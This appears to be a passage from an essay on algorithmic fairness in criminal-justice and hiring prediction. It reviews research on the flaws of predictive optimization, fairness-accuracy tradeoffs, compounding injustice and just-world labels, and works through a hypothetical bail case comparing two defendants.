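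Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization, and examined eight in detail, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. They described seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of each in all eight tools. The last column of the table considers each flaw in the case of a flawless predictor.

| Flaw | Example | Would perfect prediction of conduct remove it? |
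|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because he is moving to another city, so tutoring will not keep him | No |
| The label differs from what developers care about | Rearrest stands in for reoffending | Yes |
| The training data do not match the people scored | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Yes |
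| Social outcomes are hard to predict | People with little or no expertise in criminal justice matched the accuracy of COMPAS | Yes |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS has unequal false positive rates | Yes, because there would be no errors |
| People cannot contest decisions | The Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Partly, because people could still dispute the penalty |
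| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | A proposed score for kidney transplants would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys | No |

Most of the flaws are therefore reasons to doubt that these tools predict conduct well or equally well for everyone. The argument about desert would still apply if developers fixed all of those flaws. Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they say instead that their concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms", meaning that it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

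They want developers to prove that a tool avoids these flaws before an agency uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. That requirement is reasonable when a single agency can take away someone's liberty or children. The evidence for applying it to all such tools is weaker, because the eight cases were among the most consequential and best documented, and some of the partial evidence came from similar tools or from their own analysis. They accept that less justification is needed when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

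The alternatives also have problems. Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. This could work for college places, but they concede that it would not work for bail. Simple rules based on categories are easier to explain and contest, but organised groups can lobby for rules that favour them. Sometimes it is better to help people than to predict who will fail, for example by helping defendants get to court.

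### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan, one of the four authors of that critique, later went further and argued that it may be a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair. In this view, fairness and justice are properties of the whole system that makes decisions, including the officials who use the model and the options open to them, whereas error rates describe only the model.

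When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, for example, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, and the study that Narayanan quotes did not attribute the unequal benefit to bias in the scores. An audit of the scores alone would have missed the difference.

Tests for bias can also distract from whether a tool works. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed independent tests of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one product gave the applicant a much higher score. A product that made this mistake equally often for men and women could pass a bias audit.

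Narayanan sees some value in fairness measures because they can show that something is wrong. Public pressure over discrimination led Amazon to scrap a hiring tool and police in Britain to change a risk assessment tool. Calling fairness measures a category error is therefore too strong if that means they have no bearing on justice, but it is a mistake to treat a passed test as proof that the decisions are just.

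Narayanan also argues that the public, rather than scholars, should decide how far institutions must go to correct inequality. This answers who has the authority to choose a standard, but not whether the standard they choose is right. The curfew would be unjust even if most of the town's residents supported it.

### Fairness against accuracy

The argument about desert also casts doubt on the common assumption that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains the usual reasoning, which is that if the most accurate model makes more errors for one group, and developers cannot improve it for that group, they can equalize the errors only by making it worse for everyone else. Researchers still work within this framework. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (November 2026) estimates the best combinations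 of fairness and accuracy that any model could achieve.

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy measures how well predictions match an output variable, which is only a proxy for a normative fact. A normative fact is about what meets the right standard, such as who would be a good employee. If a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, a fairness constraint may lower the model's measured accuracy but improve the company's choices, as in Blum and Stangl's example of the biased assessor.

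*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes simulations in which Wick and others tested the idea. When they measured accuracy against simulated fair labels instead of biased ones, fairness and accuracy increased together. The result depends on the simulated fair labels being right, and for real decisions people usually disagree about which labels are right.

The curfew example shows that a trade-off between accuracy and fairness can be illusory even when the label contains no errors. If officials replaced their perfect model with one that flagged nobody, they would no longer be able to predict breaches, but they would also stop punishing people who did not deserve it. Equality between the two religions would not be enough, because officials could also achieve it by flagging people of the other religion who had broken no law.

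Cofone concludes that a genuine trade-off between fairness and accuracy requires three conditions. The definition of fairness must not already include accuracy, the output variable must closely track what matters, and that variable must be unbiased. The first condition is wrong as Cofone applies it. He counts equal false positive and false negative rates as a definition that includes accuracy, and infers that pursuing it cannot reduce accuracy. But the rates can be equal and still high. In the imaginary Group B used earlier to explain the COMPAS dispute, matching Group A's error rates would raise the total number of errors from 250 to about 308, even if every label were correct.

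The other two conditions are more persuasive. If a medical test reliably identifies a disease that is more common in one group than in another, forcing a model to diagnose both groups at the same rate means missing sick people or treating healthy ones. If the label is biased, the same constraint could help, although Cofone acknowledges that it could also correct too little or too much.

Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that even a real statistical trade-off need not involve a conflict between values. In the hospital study, the patients selected by predicted illness accounted for less of the spending than those selected by predicted cost. A manager looking for the most expensive patients would count that as a loss, but it was not a loss for a programme meant to help the sickest patients, because the model trained on illness found more of them.

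## What a fair benchmark would require

Even if records of conduct were perfect, two groups might still offend at different rates because one of them had suffered injustice. Developers could train and grade a model on the world as it is, where the groups differ, or on a corrected world, where they do not. Accurate records cannot determine which world to use or what a person deserves.

In a hypothetical country, employers discriminate against people from the South. Among men awaiting trial, Northerners worked for eight months of the past year on average, and Southerners for four. Having work makes people less likely to offend, so that a man's chance of reoffending, in percent, is

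risk = 44 − 2 × months worked.

The average risk is therefore 28 percent for Northerners and 36 percent for Southerners. Nick, from the North, and Sam, from the South, each worked for six months, so each has a 32 percent risk. Without the discrimination, Sam would have worked for ten months and his risk would be 24 percent. If a court detains everyone whose risk is at least 30 percent, should it detain both men or only Nick?

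### Trusting the data or assuming equality

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that every method for making algorithms fair relies on an assumption about how the data relate to the qualities that matter. For example, a college might want to admit students with grit but can observe only their answers to a questionnaire.

One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measured difference between any two people is almost the same as the real difference. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of real qualities, even if their measurements differ.

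Each assumption supports a different rule. If the measurements are sound, a college can treat similar people similarly by making similar decisions about people with similar data. (Even then, a yes-or-no decision will separate some nearly identical people who fall just on either side of the cut-off.) If the groups are equal, the college can avoid discrimination by giving them similar outcomes. But if the groups actually differ, similar outcomes discriminate against the better-qualified group, whose members get worse decisions than less qualified members of the other group.

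Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, apply these assumptions to reoffending, which developers usually cannot measure.

In Sam and Nick's country, the measurements are sound and the groups are not literally equal. Friedler and colleagues also allow a second version of "we're all equal", in which groups differ but decision-makers should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. They combine the two versions because the mathematics is the same, but the versions need different support. Evidence about offending could refute the claim that Northerners and Southerners are equally dangerous, but not the claim that a court ought to treat them as if they were.

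People who accept the second version can still disagree about how far back to go. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who traced such disagreements to different views of when in a person's life society should equalize opportunities. For example, a college that selects for achievement at 18 accepts the effects of bad schools, which a college would try to remove by selecting for potential at birth.

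Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that a developer's assumptions about the data matter more than whether a test compares individuals or groups. A developer who trusts the data can use either kind of test. A developer who believes that discrimination made it harder for some people to get a given score can also use either kind, adjusting the comparison to account for that.

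### When injustice justifies equal selection rates

Equal selection rates may seem the obvious correction if injustice caused the difference between two groups. Hertweck and colleagues turn this idea into a rule that requires equal rates if and only if the groups had equal potential at birth and either biased measurement or unjust circumstances have since produced a difference.

Applying the rule requires a theory of which circumstances are unjust. Suppose parents in some cultures read to their children more often, and their children do better on tests. Luck egalitarians, who think inequalities are unjust unless they result from people's own choices, would object to this advantage. Other philosophers see nothing unjust in it.

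Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule even when everyone agrees about the injustice. In their first counterexample, discrimination has forced families in a "green" group to live near polluting factories, so their babies develop a severe disorder more often than babies in an "orange" group. Treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a test identifies the cases perfectly. Suppose that without treatment, 20 of 1,000 green babies and 10 of 1,000 orange babies would develop the disorder. Treating 15 in each group would leave five green babies with the disorder and give five healthy orange babies migraines. Nobody would gain, so nobody has a complaint against the accurate test, even though its results reflect an injustice.

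In the second counterexample, rescue drones search for survivors of a flood. Orange people mostly live in a crowded city and green people in thinly populated suburbs, because each group slightly prefers neighbours of its own colour. Sending drones wherever they will save the most lives gives orange people about ten times the chance of rescue that green people have. No injustice produced this housing pattern, but Hertweck and colleagues think fairness still requires giving the suburbs a better chance, even at some cost in lives. They admit that this example is less conclusive than the first.

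Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, add to the framework both a decision's effect on people and people's moral claims to a benefit. In their examples, an interview benefits any qualified applicant, but a loan helps only a borrower who can repay it and harms one who cannot. Equal selection rates are therefore easier to defend for interviews than for loans.

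Equal rates are even harder to defend for detention, because a court could equalize them by detaining more Northerners, which would not help any Southerners. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

### Keeping the prediction and changing the response

Another approach is to leave an accurate prediction alone and correct the injustice elsewhere. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) supports this approach with a case about coins. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and enters one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 percent. The table assumes the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

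| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact about each person, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Yet it fails ten of the eleven statistical criteria he examines. It passes the other, calibration, because coins with a given label land heads equally often in either room. The failures do not come from unequal base rates, which cause the conflict between fairness tests in the COMPAS dispute.

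A single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness in every case, but not that failing it is harmless when group membership has shaped people's lives. Hedden also considers a version in which people acquired their features unjustly before entering the rooms. They are still assigned to rooms at random, so no one has suffered injustice because of their room, whereas Southerners have suffered because they are Southerners. Hedden accepts that race differs from the rooms in this respect, and that failing a criterion can be evidence of unfairness.

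Hedden advises considering remedies outside the algorithm. If a congestion charge hurts poorer drivers, for example, a city can keep the charge and cut their taxes.

Mayson (2019) takes a similar view of crime in *Bias In, Bias Out*, a law review article with almost the same title as Rambachan and Roth's paper. She compares prediction to a mirror of the past, which will show inequality in an unequal society whether a judge or an algorithm makes the prediction. In her comparison, equalizing the algorithm's results distorts the mirror, and returning to unaided judges replaces it with a cloudier one.

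Mayson argues that if the data do not fairly represent serious crime, courts have no basis for predicting it and should not predict "any arrest" instead. If the data do represent it fairly, the remedy is to change how courts respond to risk. A high risk does not mean that someone deserves blame, so it can be a reason to offer housing, training or treatment, and a false positive then does less harm. For example, a federal court programme in eastern Pennsylvania accepts only people with a medium to high risk of violent reoffending, and its judges ask how the court can help.

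This proposal depends on people receiving help that works. Mayson acknowledges that there is little evidence about which measures reduce an individual's risk. In one policing strategy meant to combine support with threats of punishment, the support tended to disappear in practice. Mayson would also let courts detain people who pose an acute threat, and in making those decisions, the courts would still have to choose between Sam's real risk and his corrected one.

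### Making an old injustice worse

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) explains why it might be wrong to act even on an accurate prediction. She is mainly concerned with injustices that shaped the facts themselves, which better measurement cannot correct.

In Hellman's account, someone compounds an injustice by treating it, or its immediate effects, as a reason to do something that makes the victim worse off. For example, a life insurer might charge a woman more because her partner has abused her. The higher price accurately reflects her greater risk of death, but it adds a financial harm to the physical one.

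Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, one that other reasons can outweigh. Someone may leave a violent partner even if earlier abuse helped make the partner violent. A lone insurer that ignored abuse could lose customers to its competitors, so a law may have to require all insurers to ignore it. In hiring and lending, the principle may help only people who narrowly miss the usual standard.

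If a judge detains Sam because he worked for only six months, the judge uses an effect of discrimination as a reason to make Sam worse off. Hellman's principle counts against detaining him. The danger to other people counts in favour of it, and the principle gives no way to weigh the two.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that the problem lies in a decision's future effects rather than in the person's history. When disadvantage follows racial lines, it encourages stereotypes, concentrates poverty and limits the next generation's opportunities. Accurate selection can reproduce that pattern. Eidelson's objection would apply even to an omniscient employer who always chose the best candidates, if most of those chosen were White men.

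Hellman's principle and Eidelson's objection can apply to different cases. If an earthquake rather than discrimination had ruined the South's economy, nobody would have wronged Sam, so Hellman's principle would not apply to him, although Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. Eidelson's objection could still apply if region were an important social division. If one employer had cheated Nick out of a job, Hellman's principle would apply to him but Eidelson's objection would not.

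Neither view requires changing the label. Eidelson cites Kleinberg and others, who advise people who care about the make-up of the selected group to keep the most accurate prediction and change how they use it, for example by setting different thresholds.

### Labels for a just world

Other researchers would build the correction into the data by using just-world labels, which are estimates of what would have happened to each person without the injustice.

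A related idea, counterfactual fairness, requires a model to make the same prediction for a person as it would if he had belonged to another group. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* gives the definition, for a person with features x in group a, as

Pr(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ is the prediction, U represents background facts that stay fixed, and A←a′ means changing the person's group to a′ in the causal model.

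Sam worked for two months more than the average Southerner, so the modeller infers that something about him, such as skill or luck, adds two months. The modeller then imagines a Northerner with the same advantage, who would have worked for ten months, and compares the predictions for the two. A model that uses months worked predicts 32 percent for the real Sam and 24 percent for the imagined Northerner, so it fails. A model that uses only the difference from each group's average passes.

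In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) propose adjusting real data to approximate a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, in which protected attributes such as race have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. Developers would then train and test the model on the adjusted data. The proposal starts from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally.

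In such a world, Sam's risk is 24 percent and Nick's is still 32 percent. These numbers depend on several choices by the modeller.

| Choice | Assumption in the example | Result of a different assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: does work reduce offending? | Each month of work lowers risk by two points | If addiction causes both unemployment and offending, more work alone would have left Sam's risk at 32% |
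| Causal: how much work did Southerners lose because of their origin? | Four months | If they lost two months, Sam's corrected risk is 28% |
| Moral: which losses should the modeller remove? | All four months | If one month reflects time spent caring for relatives, and the modeller accepts that difference, Sam's corrected risk is 26% |
| Moral: which group's treatment is the standard? | The Northerners' | If it is the Southerners', Sam's risk is 32% and Nick's is 40% |

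A modeller would also have to correct the training labels. If 360 of 1,000 Southerners in the data reoffended, but only 280 would have done so without discrimination, 80 labels must change from yes to no, and the records do not show which ones.

Bothmann and colleagues divide the moral choices into three questions: what makes people equal for the purpose of the decision, which attributes to protect, and how a person's treatment should depend on the result. For bail, the answer to the first question might combine the type of crime with the probability of reoffending.

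*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* proves that a model trained in the corrected world satisfies demographic parity, error rate balance and predictive parity together. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which has an exception for equal base rates. Equal base rates alone would not be enough, as Hedden's rooms example shows, and the proof also requires the corrected features to be independent of group membership. The paper justifies equal base rates by presuming that real-world differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection, which its theorem cannot test.

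*Privilege Scores* (2025) measures advantage or disadvantage as the gap between predictions in the real and corrected worlds. In Sam's case, the gap is eight percentage points.

### Objections to just-world labels

One objection is that nobody can check the labels. In a simulation, researchers can compare their adjusted data with the true corrected world because they created both. For real data, *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* proposes an indirect test, gradually tightening a fairness constraint to see whether accuracy falls. The adjusted data passed in the paper's experiments with simulated data and American mortgage records. But passing shows only that little conflict remains between the constraint and the adjusted labels. A wrong causal model could also pass if it removed the differences between groups.

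Mayson objects more broadly that adjusting data to fit a preferred scenario produces a picture that matches neither the data nor "any demonstrable reality". Defenders of adjustment can reply that using raw records also requires an untested assumption about what they represent. That is a good criticism of raw records, but their assumption can be checked more directly. A good enough survey could measure how many Southerners reoffended, but no survey could measure how many would have reoffended in a country that never discriminated against them. Experiments could still test parts of the causal model, such as whether jobs reduce offending.

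A more serious objection is that a just-world label can understate real danger. Among 1,000 Southerners like Sam, the corrected label predicts 240 reoffenders, but 320 will reoffend. Many victims of the other 80 may belong to the group the correction was meant to help, since most violence in the 16-state arrest study was between people of the same race.

Mayson makes a similar argument against equalizing error rates. If a tool misses half of all rearrests in each group, it misses more of them in the group with more rearrests. Mayson also cites Corbett-Davies and others, who estimated from the Broward County data that equalizing false positive rates without detaining more people would increase violent crime by 7 percent, and that 17 percent of those detained would be low-risk. Like other estimates of the downsides of fairness constraints, this one depends on recorded arrests.

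Defenders can reply that detention harms the same communities by taking away parents and wages. A court should count that harm, but it can do so without understating the danger. Just-world labels are easier to defend when mistakes do not endanger a third party, as when choosing people for a training course.

Critics can also object that such labels turn a political choice into a technical step. In the example, the correction subtracts eight percentage points from every Southerner's risk, so detaining people whose corrected risk is at least 30 percent has the same effect as detaining Northerners whose real risk is at least 30 percent and Southerners whose real risk is at least 38 percent. This policy is harder to notice in a corrected label than in two explicit thresholds, which would let everyone see that the court tolerates more risk from Southerners and let a legislature debate whether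 it should.

Bothmann and colleagues reply that their method requires officials to answer only moral questions they already face without machine learning. This is convincing for questions such as which attributes to protect, but less so for the causal model, where a technical decision about whether work reduces offending can change who goes to jail. Publishing both the real and the corrected predictions would at least show how much difference the modeller's choices made.

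### Five benchmarks compared

The main candidates for a benchmark need different evidence and give power to different people.

| Benchmark | What it needs | Who decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Existing data, such as arrests | Officials who create the records and developers who choose among them | It repeats errors in detection and treats the effects of injustice as ordinary facts |
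| Corrected record | Independent evidence of what the records miss, such as surveys | Researchers who choose the evidence and assumptions | The correction may be wrong, and even a perfect one leaves unjust differences in conduct |
| Just-world label | A causal model and a list of the effects to remove | Ideally a legislature or court, but often the modeller | Nobody can observe the corrected world, and the label may hide real danger |
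| Considered human judgement | Good information, time and a clear standard | The people who judge and whoever selects them | Judges may share a prejudice, and answers can change when the question is about facts rather than a rule |
| Effect of the decision on people | Evidence of what would happen under each available option | Whoever decides how to weigh the benefits and harms | Effects are hard to estimate, and a good total can conceal severe harm to a few people |

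For Sam, a raw record would show only whether police arrested him again. A corrected record would support a risk estimate of 32 percent, and a just-world label would give 24 percent. A panel might agree that Sam is as dangerous as Nick but think the state owes him more effort to keep him out of detention because it tolerated the discrimination.

These benchmarks can work together. A court that wants to protect potential victims needs to know the real risk, which a just-world label doesn't measure. That label could still help a court or legislature see how much of the risk comes from discrimination. Considered judgement could then set limits on what the court may do to Sam, and evidence about effects could help the court choose among the permitted options.

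One of those options might be to release Sam and find him a job. Mayson acknowledges that the evidence that such support works is thin. But if the causal assumptions in the example are right, four more months of work would lower his real risk to 24 percent, the same figure he gets under the just-world label while he is still out of work.
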